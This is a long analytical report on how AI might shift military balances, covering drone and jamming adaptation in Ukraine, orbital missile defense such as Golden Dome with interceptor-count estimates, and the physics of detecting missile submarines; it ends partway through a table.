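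Onboard target recognition is another way to counter jamming. The pilot chooses a target, the drone's computer locks on to it in the camera image, and the drone can finish the attack even if it loses the radio link. Sweijs and colleagues describe Ukrainian firms developing this, along with software that navigates by camera instead of by satellite. It is hard to say how long Russia took to match it, because a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred meters looks from the outside like one flown by a pilot. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that Ukraine now uses such guidance in cheap drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometers. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones of this range in May 2026.

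### Interceptor drones and faster targets

In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV drone for the first time. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by early 2026 its forces were receiving 1,500 a day.

The most important target for Ukraine's interceptor drones is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that costs Russia about $35,000. If Ukraine shoots one down with a $1 million missile, it spends about $29 for each dollar Russia spent. An interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000. Even if Ukraine needs three of the most expensive ones to stop a Shahed, it spends about 43 cents for each dollar Russia spent.

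By May 2026, Russia was fitting some of its Shaheds with jammers to disrupt the interceptors, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Upgrades Shahed Drones With EW Systems to Jam Ukrainian Defenses* (2026). That was more than two years after the first interception, but only about a year after Ukraine began building interceptors in large numbers. Ukraine still stopped 92 percent of the Shaheds that month.

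Jet-powered drones were harder for Ukraine to stop. Its fastest interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometers an hour, too slow to catch the ones that were getting through to Kyiv in September 2026. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the jet-powered drones could leave mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute.

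A new Ukrainian interceptor had shot down some of these drones by September 22. On October 2, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said he expected about 400 of one fast interceptor model by the end of the month, according to NV's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). At the early 2026 delivery rate, Ukraine's forces received 400 of the older interceptors in less than seven hours. Manufacturers quoted in ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) thought it could take up to six months to build enough of the new interceptors and train their pilots.

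### Satellite-guided weapons that began to miss

Signals from navigation satellites are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a fairly small transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. American weapons that depended on these signals lost much of their accuracy in Ukraine.

The best-documented case is Excalibur, a guided artillery shell. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments that put its hit rate at more than 50 percent in early 2023 and below 10 percent several months later. Patt gives a steeper drop, from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery* reports that a US Army official later repeated his figures, but that is not independent confirmation. The Ukrainian assessments also include the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and that many landed unobserved. The drop in accuracy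 is well supported, but its speed is less certain.

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one, surprised Russia in February 2023. Within weeks, Russian jamming was making the bombs miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturers delivered better guidance in May, but Russia stepped up its jamming and hit rates reached a low in July. Even so, the hit rate was above 60 percent for much of the year.

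Jamming affected some guided weapons less. The GBU-39, a smaller American bomb, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time. Ukrainian officials found the British Storm Shadow missile harder to jam because it has two other ways to navigate, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map.

Russia had the same problem with its glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs with wings and satellite guidance. According to JAPCC's *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, Russia was dropping about 3,500 a month by early 2025. Around then, it introduced new antennas that defeated the Lima jammers. Cascade's engineers took three months to develop a version of Lima that worked against the new antennas. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025) reports that Russia also extended its bombs' range to get around the jammers. These intervals are a little shorter than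 in the wartime radar contest over the Bay of Biscay, where one side or the other changed its methods about every five months.

### Production on both sides

The figures in this table all come from Ukrainian officials or the Ukrainian press. Some are plans, and Ukraine's General Staff has an interest in stressing the Russian threat.

| Year | Ukraine, military drones of all kinds | Russia, FPV drones only |
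|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | – |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned in January, later raised to 10 million | More than 7 million planned |

The Ukrainian output figures and the January plan come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), and the higher target comes from TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) gives the General Staff's estimate for Russia. Molloy reports that Ukraine built 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, but the defense minister put deliveries to the armed forces that year at 3 million, according to Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025).

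Even by the lower count, Ukraine had only about one confirmed strike for every four FPV drones delivered. The true rate was probably lower, because the strikes include those by bomber drones, which can fly many missions. When most drones miss, numbers can make up for quality. If one army hits with 30 percent of its drones and the other with 20 percent, the second needs only 50 percent more drones to score as many hits.

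According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine but deploys a design in volume once it has proved effective. Ukraine had a prototype fiber-optic drone before Russia did and copied the Russian model within a week, but Russia still gained the advantage on the supply roads.

Neither army has gained lasting superiority from drones. Sweijs and colleagues describe a zone 10 to 15 kilometers deep, and up to 30 in places, where almost anything that moves risks attack. Soldiers there hide in groups of about five. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, thinks Ukraine relies too heavily on drones and that this plays to Russia's strengths, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI*. Bad weather can ground or blind drones. In November 2025, several days of fog allowed a Russian column to attack Pokrovsk, though drones would normally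 have destroyed the column.

### How far this applies to submarines and satellites

The war supports the argument that AI could bring new weapons into service quickly, at least for cheap weapons that depend on software. Armies there have turned ideas into changes in the field within weeks, and AI could shorten much of the remaining design and programming work. But each side can buy the same parts, examine the other's wreckage and rewrite its own software, so it has usually found a way to counter the other's changes within months.

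AI would matter most if only one side had it. Suppose one army fields an important new version every six weeks and its rival needs three months to counter each one. The first army will then always have a version that the rival cannot yet stop. If AI doubles the speed of both armies, the first army keeps this advantage but does not increase it. If only the rival speeds up, and can counter each version in less than six weeks, the first army will sometimes have no version that the rival cannot stop.

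A brief advantage could still decide a short war if the attacker used a large stock of new weapons at once. JDAM worked well for its first few weeks, but Ukraine had no such stock. Building one in peacetime is risky, because a rival who learns the frequencies or the guidance method can prepare a countermeasure before the war starts.

Almost none of the conditions that let drone designs change quickly apply to submarines. A navy cannot lose a hundred submarines to find out which design works, and it rarely gets to test one against a real enemy. Even if AI quickly designed a quieter hull or propulsion system, building and testing it would still take years. With no wreckage to study, a rival would also learn less, so an advantage at sea might last longer once a navy had fielded it.

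Satellites fall in between, because operators can send new software to a satellite in orbit but usually have to launch another one to change its antennas or sensors. Even software can be slow to change in a machine as complex as a satellite or an F-35. A network of many cheap satellites, replaced every few years, would be easier to update than a few large ones.

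## Defense against nuclear missiles

The United States would also need a network of many cheap satellites, replaced every few years, to shoot down nuclear missiles shortly after launch. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve missile defense dramatically. Of all the advances he predicts, this one would probably change the balance of power most, because a state that could stop its rival's missiles would have much less reason to fear retaliation. Lamb and Grego (2025), in *Golden Dome*, estimate that the United States has spent almost $500 billion on missile defense over seventy years, but conclude that no system has yet been shown capable of intercepting even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

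### Three phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to reach its target, and each phase of the flight gives the defender a different problem.

In the boost phase, while the motors burn, the missile is a single large target with a bright exhaust that satellites can see from far away. But the phase lasts only three to five minutes, and in that time the defender has to detect the launch, decide that it is an attack and get an interceptor to the missile. Russian and Chinese silos are so far inland that ships and ground bases are out of range, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit already.

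Hitting the missile late in this phase may not help much. Many ICBMs carry several warheads on a small maneuvering stage called a bus, which releases them one by one after the main motors stop. Any warheads already released will continue to their targets. Even an early hit may destroy the rocket but leave intact a warhead that then falls short of its target, possibly on a friendly country.

In midcourse, the warheads coast through space for about twenty minutes. The defender has more time, but the attacker can release decoys such as balloons shaped like warheads. A balloon and a warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter balloon, so an interceptor's sensors must tell them apart.

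The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. Air slows light decoys and exposes them, but the defender has less than a minute left. In that time, an interceptor can protect only the area around it, so covering a whole country would take a huge number of sites. Tom Karako, a missile defense expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defense system can protect the entire United States all the time.

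### Brilliant Pebbles and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program that he hoped would make nuclear missiles useless. Critics called it "Star Wars". Proposals included lasers and particle-beam weapons in space, according to the Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion*.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions for a defense against nuclear missiles in a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985. The defense had to be survivable, because otherwise an enemy would be tempted to attack it first. It also had to be cheaper to expand than the offense it was meant to stop, which means a cost-exchange ratio below one. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the speech as part of a wider plan for reducing nuclear arms.

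The program's most practical idea was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit. Each would sit inside a protective satellite called a life jacket and carry its own sensors, so it could find targets without help from other satellites. The physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued in 1990 that the system would pass Nitze's cost test, and proposed a trial of 100 interceptors for $1 billion. The first full phase would have had 4,600. In 1991 Congress's auditors put the cost at about $1.4 million per interceptor, or $3.4 million in today's money. Supporters assumed interceptors that could reach 6 kilometers a second, but a failed test in 1992 was meant to try out one capable of only 2. The government cancelled the program in 1993.

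### The ground-based interceptors

The United States did build a smaller defense against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Its 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, are designed to hit warheads in midcourse. The system has hit its target in a little more than half of about twenty intercept tests since 1999. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* describes a December 2023 test launch of an upgraded interceptor.

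Suppose each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting, and the defender fires four at each warhead. If the chances are independent, at least one will hit about 96 percent of the time. Against ten warheads, the defender would stop all of them about 66 percent of the time and use 40 of the 44 interceptors.

The interceptors' chances of success are unlikely to be independent. If a decoy fools one interceptor, it will probably fool the three behind it, because they have the same sensors and software. The crews also knew when each test would take place and roughly what to expect, which they would not in a war. The test record is therefore better evidence that the hardware can hit a known object in space than that it could stop an attacker who is trying to fool it.

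### How many interceptors a defense in orbit needs

Interceptors in orbit could strike a missile before it releases its decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the earth every hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach the missile. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a September 2026 study by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, uses a simple model by Canavan and Teller to calculate how many interceptors a defender would need.

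The model starts with how far an interceptor can travel before the missile's motors stop:

reach = interceptor speed × (burn time − release time) + radius of the launch area

Release time is the delay between the missile's launch and the interceptor's departure. It covers detecting the launch, judging whether it is an attack and choosing an interceptor. The radius is included because an interceptor only has to reach the near edge of the launch area.

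The interceptors in reach are those inside a circle of that radius. The whole constellation is spread over a band of the earth that extends equally far north and south of the equator, up to the latitude of the northernmost launch site. Dividing the area of the circle by the area of the band gives

share in reach ≈ (reach / earth's diameter)² / sin(highest latitude)

and the number required is then

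interceptors = missiles launched together / share in reach

In one case, Stein and colleagues examine a North Korean base with four mobile missiles. They imagine a future missile that burns for only 100 seconds and an interceptor that launches 30 seconds after the missile and travels at 4 kilometers a second. The interceptor has 70 seconds to travel, so it can reach about 280 kilometers. Given the earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometers and the 42.9-degree latitude of North Korea's northern edge, about one interceptor in 1,400 is within reach. Stopping four missiles therefore takes about 5,600 interceptors, consistent with the study's figure of over 5,000.

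The next table applies the formula to China's silo field near Hami, where 110 silos lie within 25 kilometers of the center, as far north as 42.45 degrees. Stein and colleagues estimate that the missiles there burn for about 190 seconds. We calculated the numbers in the table, again for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers a second.

| Release time | Interceptors for a 190-second burn | Interceptors for a 100-second burn |
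|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 201,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,000 | 130,000 |
| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 90,000 |
| None | 20,000 | 67,000 |

Faster decisions by AI could cut the release time from 45 seconds to roughly 15, which would save the defender about 10,000 interceptors. If China then replaced its missiles with ones that burn for 100 seconds, the defender would need almost four times as many interceptors as before. Even a defender who reacted instantly would need 67,000 interceptors. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites.

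Burn time matters so much because the size of the constellation in the model depends on the square of the reach. Canavan and Teller assumed that a defender would have 600 seconds to hit the SS-18, the Soviet Union's largest missile. Using data on a space rocket built from the same stages, Stein and colleagues calculate that the SS-18's motors burn for only 245 to 264 seconds. Canavan and Teller had included the time the bus takes to deploy its warheads, but most of the warheads are gone by the end of that period. With a release time of 30 seconds, using 250 seconds in the formula instead of 600 makes the constellation more than six times as large.

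Russia is replacing the SS-18 with the Sarmat, another heavy missile, which can reach the United States over the South Pole and so avoid many American radars. If hits up to 100 seconds after the motors stop count as successes, the formula gives only about 2,600 interceptors for the 34 silos in the larger of the two fields. But such a defense would let most of the warheads through, because the missile's bus would already have released them.

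The model is crude, and most of its simplifications favor the defender. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed at once, which matters a great deal in a 70-second chase. It also assumes one interceptor per missile, so firing two at each would double every number in the table. But satellites in tilted orbits bunch near their highest latitude, which gives the silo fields somewhat better coverage than average. Canavan and Teller thought their approximation of the area was within 10 to 20 percent of exact results.

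### Golden Dome and the CBO estimate

In January 2025, President Trump revived the idea by ordering a national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit and protect the country from large powers as well as small ones. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that Golden Dome would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptor satellites, which together could engage just ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), drag from the thin air at 300 to 500 kilometers would limit each satellite's life to five years, so the government would have to buy nearly 1,600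 replacements a year. Defense One (2026) reports that without the interceptors in orbit, the 20-year cost would fall to $448 billion.

CBO's figures fit the simple model well. CBO allowed two shots at each missile, so 20 of the 7,800 satellites must always be within reach. If the satellites are in near-polar orbits, which cover almost the whole earth, each needs a reach of about 645 kilometers. An interceptor flying at 4 kilometers a second would cover that distance in 161 seconds. If the missile burns for three minutes, that leaves about 20 seconds to detect it and decide whether to fire.

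General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. He has repeatedly said that outside estimates misunderstand its design. He may well be right, since CBO had to guess at the design from the president's order. David Mosher, who directs CBO's national security analysis, said in August that the Pentagon had refused his office's requests for briefings. Guetlein has also told Congress that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production unless they are affordable. His figure and CBO's could both be right, because they may describe different systems.

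Officials' statements since then suggest a smaller system. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that on September 17 Guetlein publicly described the program's priorities for the first time: defending against a surprise attack on the country's leaders and an attack by a "rogue nation". The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing equipment. The second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technologies such as lasers and other directed-energy weapons. This system would not stop a full Russian or Chinese attack. CBO's much more expensive system would not either, according to the passages quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

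Golden Dome ran its first large tests in 2026, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that they checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies developing orbital interceptors also passed ground tests of components, including running spacecraft engines and moving data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027, and in the first round an interceptor will only have to reach a chosen point in space.

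Supporters such as Obering (2026), in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, argue that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was under Reagan in the 1980s. Starlink supports this argument by showing that a company can build and launch thousands of satellites, but communications satellites don't have to chase missiles as space-based interceptors would.

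Congress may also limit the program. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators want an independent cost estimate and would provide about $9.8 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Pentagon had asked for $17.5 billion, most of it outside the normal budget. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the control system had "passed with flying colors", but the program has released few details of the tests.

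### China's reported test in orbit

China may have been the first to try to intercept a missile from orbit. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites three unnamed people who said that the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile in late October at a missile launched from Earth. They did not say whether the projectile hit. American officials also see the weapon as a threat to satellites, which are easier targets than missiles because they follow predictable paths.

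Outside evidence of a test is thin. The tracking company LeoLabs did not notice one at the time. When it looked again, it found minor signs of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27, but too few to confirm a test, according to *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026). *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that other observers noted that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile launch on October 31.

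If the report is right, China carried out a new kind of weapons test in orbit without public trackers noticing for about a month. A working defense would be harder to miss than a single test. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Reuters that China would face the same problem as Golden Dome and would need "thousands and thousands of interceptors". Rivals could count the launches and would have years to respond.

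### Could AI make interceptors cheap enough?

Defending against nuclear missiles is hard partly because it is expensive, and AI could lower the cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI would get these savings before its rival did. Pimpale thinks it could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, even without better robots.

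His argument depends on how much of an aerospace company's spending goes to office work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending. Sales, legal work and administration account for another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what the companies sell, including materials, parts, and the wages of technicians and production engineers.

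These figures alone don't support Pimpale's tenfold saving. If AI made all the research and administration free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they do now, so costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut direct costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that the prices of parts also include office work. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over few sales.

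That argument is good for a company that makes ten satellites a year but weaker for a constellation. An order for 7,800 interceptors would spread the cost of design and testing over thousands of units even without AI. The remaining cost would be mostly materials, factory work and checking each unit, where AI that cannot do physical work would save less.

Launch prices also limit how much AI could reduce the cost of the constellation. CBO assumed $500 per kilogram, a price it expects from the next generation of large rockets, which makes launch less than 5 percent of the total. If launch were 5 percent and AI cut all other costs tenfold, the total would fall about sevenfold. SpaceX now charges customers about $4,200 per kilogram, more than eight times CBO's figure. At that price, the same AI savings would reduce the total less than threefold. If each interceptor weighed a ton, launching 90,000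 would take more than 5,000 Falcon 9 flights, and replacing a fifth of them each year would take another 1,000 flights a year.

Pimpale illustrates the cost-exchange ratio with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, which would make it sensible to build more interceptors. That is a hundredfold cut, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

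The example also assumes one interceptor per missile, which might be enough for a ground-based defense. A defender with interceptors in orbit must also buy all those that will be over the wrong place when a missile is launched. The table below shows our calculation of the initial cost of offsetting one more missile if the defender fires two interceptors at each. The Chinese cases use a release time of 30 seconds and a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, excluding launch, which Stein and colleagues call an unlikely best case.

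| Case | Interceptors per extra missile | Cost now | Cost after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's system, $22 million per satellite | 780 | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Chinese silos, 190-second burn | 500 | $640 million | $64 million |
| Chinese silos, 100-second burn | 2,400 | $3.1 billion | $310 million |

If one more missile in its silo costs the attacker $200 million, the defender passes Nitze's cost test in only one of these cases, which combines the cheapest interceptors, a tenfold saving from AI, and a rival that keeps its slow-burning missiles. So Pimpale's claim could be right, but only if every assumption favors it. Prices of existing weapons suggest that $1.3 million is far too low. The ground-based system's kill vehicle, the part that hits the warhead, costs about $60 million in today's money, although the government bought few of them.

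The table also leaves out the cost of replacing satellites, which last five years, while a missile can sit in its silo for decades. CBO expects that keeping 7,800 satellites in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 in total, so the defender would pay almost four times the initial price over that period. Even the favorable case would then cost around $250 million per missile and fail the test. Satellites that could refuel in orbit might last longer, but Stein and colleagues point out that refueling thousands of them would be a large and risky operation.

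Aschenbrenner's version of the argument goes further, because his robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every missile, which is about the number an orbital defense would need. If such factories existed and launch became equally cheap, that defense would no longer be prohibitively expensive, even against fast-burning missiles. His case depends on whether the factories, rocket fleet and fuel supply could grow that much before the rival adapted.

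### What a rival could do about it

A country that fears a missile defense in orbit can respond in several ways, some of them cheap. Soviet scientists worked out these responses in the 1980s, and Chinese officials reportedly said China would take the same approach.

The most effective countermeasure is to shorten the missile's burn. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would weigh only about 5 percent more than an ordinary one. A report to a panel that advised Reagan's program found that a 60-second burn was possible with the loss of less than a fifth of the payload. With a 60-second burn and a release time of 15 seconds, the formula gives about 290,000 interceptors needed against the Chinese silo field. Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M missile, in service since the 1990s, with a faster burn to make it harder to intercept.

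An attacker can also give each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that the warheads separate as soon as the main motors stop. The defender can then no longer intercept a bus while it still carries most of its warheads. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017. Both changes reduce payload somewhat, so a missile might carry fewer warheads.

Other responses target the satellites. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small missiles launched from the ground could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. China and Russia have both tested weapons that can destroy satellites, though Stein and colleagues think these cost much more than the missiles in the Livermore study. Both countries also have ground-based lasers that can dazzle a satellite's sensors, and American officials have said that Russia is working on a nuclear weapon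 for use in orbit.

An attacker could open a gap in the constellation by destroying only the interceptors within reach of its silos. In the Chinese case, that is about 110 of the 27,000 at any moment, although others would move into the gap within two or three minutes. Cheap unarmed rockets could have a similar effect by drawing the interceptors away just before the real missiles left. A system that reacts in 15 seconds would be especially vulnerable to these decoys because it would leave no time for a person to judge what the launch was. It might also fire at a peaceful space rocket.

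All this makes Nitze's first condition, survivability, as hard to meet as the second. The defender could protect the satellites with armor, decoys or escorts, but these would also have to be put into orbit and would wear out as quickly as the satellites.

Pimpale could fairly answer that countermeasures also take time and money. A rival without advanced AI would have to design, test and install hundreds of new missiles at the old prices. If the leader completed its constellation in three years and the rival needed ten to replace its missiles, the leader would have an advantage for up to seven years. Anti-satellite weapons and Russia's fast-burning missiles would shorten that period because both already exist.

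### What AI could improve, and what geometry fixes

AI could probably help most in midcourse, where the problem is telling warheads from decoys. Objects that look alike may still cool, wobble or reflect radar differently, and AI is good at finding such patterns in noisy data. However, it needs examples to learn from, and a rival can keep its best decoys secret until a war. It can also disguise the warhead, for instance by putting it inside a balloon like the empty ones around it. If the sensors then detect no difference between the warhead and the decoys, better software cannot tell them apart.

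Control software is another good use for AI. In a large defense, the software has to choose within seconds which of thousands of interceptors to send after each missile, while some interceptors fail and others move out of range. Golden Dome's first tests focused on command and control, which Guetlein has called the program's "secret sauce". AI could also make it cheaper to design the satellites and find faults before launch.

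The gains from faster decisions run out quickly. In the Chinese case with a 190-second burn, cutting the release time from 45 seconds to zero reduces the number of satellites needed by about 40 percent. Beyond that, even a more capable AI cannot give the interceptors more time, because the attacker chooses how long the missiles burn. The interceptor satellites also orbit too low to stay fixed over a silo field.

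Faster interceptors would help more. At 6 kilometers a second instead of 4, with a 30-second release time, the number for the Chinese silos falls from about 27,000 to 12,000. The obstacle is fuel. For a single-stage rocket, ignoring the weight of tanks and engines,

starting weight / final weight = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

Chemical rockets typically have an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers a second. At that speed, an interceptor must start at 3.8 times its final weight to gain 4 kilometers a second, 7.4 times to gain 6, and 14.4 times to gain 8. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate that an interceptor capable of 9.9 kilometers a second would weigh nearly 20 tons. AI might reduce these weights by finding lighter materials or somewhat better propellants, or by shrinking the kill vehicle, which would make everything behind it lighter too.

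### Stopping only the survivors of a first strike

A defense that could never stop a full attack might still stop a weakened one. Pimpale imagines the leader first destroying most of the rival's nuclear weapons on the ground and at sea, then using interceptors against whatever was left.

This greatly reduces the number of interceptors needed. If only 11 of the 110 Chinese missiles survived to launch, the formula gives about 2,700 interceptors, or 5,500 with two for each missile. Both figures are below the 7,800 in CBO's system. China might therefore see a threat in a constellation that American officials describe as protection against North Korea. CBO notes that the effect of such a defense depends on how capable rivals believe it is, and that they might build more missiles to make sure some get through.

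The plan would still be extremely risky, since one missed warhead could destroy a city. The leader would also have to find almost all of the rival's submarines and mobile launchers before they could fire.

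## Finding submarines and mobile missile launchers

To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would first have to find the rival's hidden weapons. The United States hides nuclear missiles in submarines. Russia and China do too, and they also put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. Faster research could help find these weapons, but how much it could reveal underwater depends on the physics of the ocean.

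### Why the ocean hides submarines

Seawater absorbs light and radio waves. Even the very low radio frequencies that navies use to send orders reach only tens of meters down, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Sound travels much farther, but it bends toward water where it moves more slowly, and its speed changes with temperature, salt and pressure. Some layers of water trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles, while others bend it away from nearby listeners. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming will change how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well submarines can hide.

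Submarine hunters rely mostly on passive sonar, which listens without making any sound. Modern nuclear submarines are often quieter than the sea around them. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) points out that submarines sometimes collide because neither crew can hear the other. A British and a French missile submarine did so in the Atlantic in 2009.

Sonar engineers measure sound in decibels, and each 10 decibels multiplies its power by ten. A listener can detect a submarine if

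SL − TL − (NL − AG) ≥ DT

where SL is the loudness of the submarine, TL the loss on the way to the listener, and NL the background noise. AG is the advantage over the noise that the listener gets from a large array of microphones and good software. DT is the margin by which the signal must stand out. If sound spreads in all directions, the loss over a distance *r* grows as 20 × log *r*. If a layer traps the sound, the loss grows only as 10 × log *r*.

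Suppose AI improves the processing by 10 decibels. The listener can then tolerate 10 decibels more loss, so the detection range grows by a factor of

10^(10/20) ≈ 3 if the sound spreads in all directions, or 10^(10/10) = 10 if a layer traps it.

A range of 5 kilometers would become about 16 kilometers in the first case and 50 in the second. But if the rival made its submarines 10 decibels quieter, the range would return to 5 kilometers in both cases.

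Natural variation can be larger than the gain from AI. Stefanick reports that near the Chinese island of Hainan, sound loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, growing ship traffic has recently raised background noise by about 10 decibels a decade, which would cancel the AI gain in ten years. He also cites Chinese naval researchers who estimated how far away American sonar could detect a submarine in the Miyako Strait, which is near Okinawa and 250 kilometers wide. For a slow submarine, they put the range at 1 to 6 kilometers for an array towed behind a ship and 5 to 63 kilometers for a much larger array on the seabed.

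### The Cold War window

Submarines were less safe in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones. The early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come close to the United States, and most passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. The United States laid a network of seabed microphones there, called SOSUS, which picked up sound carried over long distances by a deep layer of water. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. American attack submarines could follow a Soviet submarine for long periods because they could keep up while staying quiet.

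Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in "bastions", areas near home that the rest of the navy could defend. The Americans followed them with towed microphones and tapped Soviet communication cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were", though his count included submarines in port. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organization, cites work by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on this period. He says the Americans tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realize, but never well enough to destroy the whole force at once.

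Quieter submarines then ended this advantage. The Soviet Akula class was about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class, and Stefanick thinks Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. China's missile submarines are widely considered noisier than Russia's, but in 2018 a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that the Navy could not be sure of finding even those once a crisis had begun. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to search with, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

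This window lasted for about two decades, while the radar advantages of the Second World War lasted for months. A likely reason is that the Soviet Union had to build new submarines to close the window, whereas Germany only had to give its U-boats new receivers or different orders.

### What AI could add to sonar

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose missile submarines. He found that only one of them, AI processing of passive sonar, can improve detection, and only incrementally. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines will emerge in the coming decades. In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he explained that advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current technical limits; better sensors also pick up ocean noise more clearly.

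Software can help recognize a submarine's pattern within that noise. According to Stefanick, neural networks do this best when combined with ocean physics and older methods, and they do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. They also need to be trained on recordings. A navy can record its own waters all year, so AI may help it find intruding attack submarines more than it helps those submarines find its missile submarines.

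Greater sensitivity also produces more false alarms. A network of sensors that makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every million would produce 24 false contacts a day. If the operators made it sensitive enough to detect fainter submarines and the error rate rose to one in 100,000, it would produce 240 a day, and someone would have to investigate each one. The defender can cheaply create more false contacts by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

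Stefanick also calculates how long a search would take. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers of Russian or Chinese home waters. His assumptions strongly favor the hunters. They know which fifth of the area each target is in, they detect everything within 10 kilometers, they have no false alarms, and nobody interferes with them. Two hunters could then sweep one fifth of the area in about 60 days. But a moving target can slip into water that they have already searched, so the chance of finding it within *t* days is

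1 − e^(−*t*/60)

The chance of finding all five is this figure to the fifth power. The first row of the table uses Stefanick's assumptions, and the other two add a 10-decibel gain.

| Detection range | All five found in 10 days | In 60 days | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Under 0.1% | 10% | 77% |
| 32 km (sound spreads in all directions) | 1% | 81% | Over 99% |
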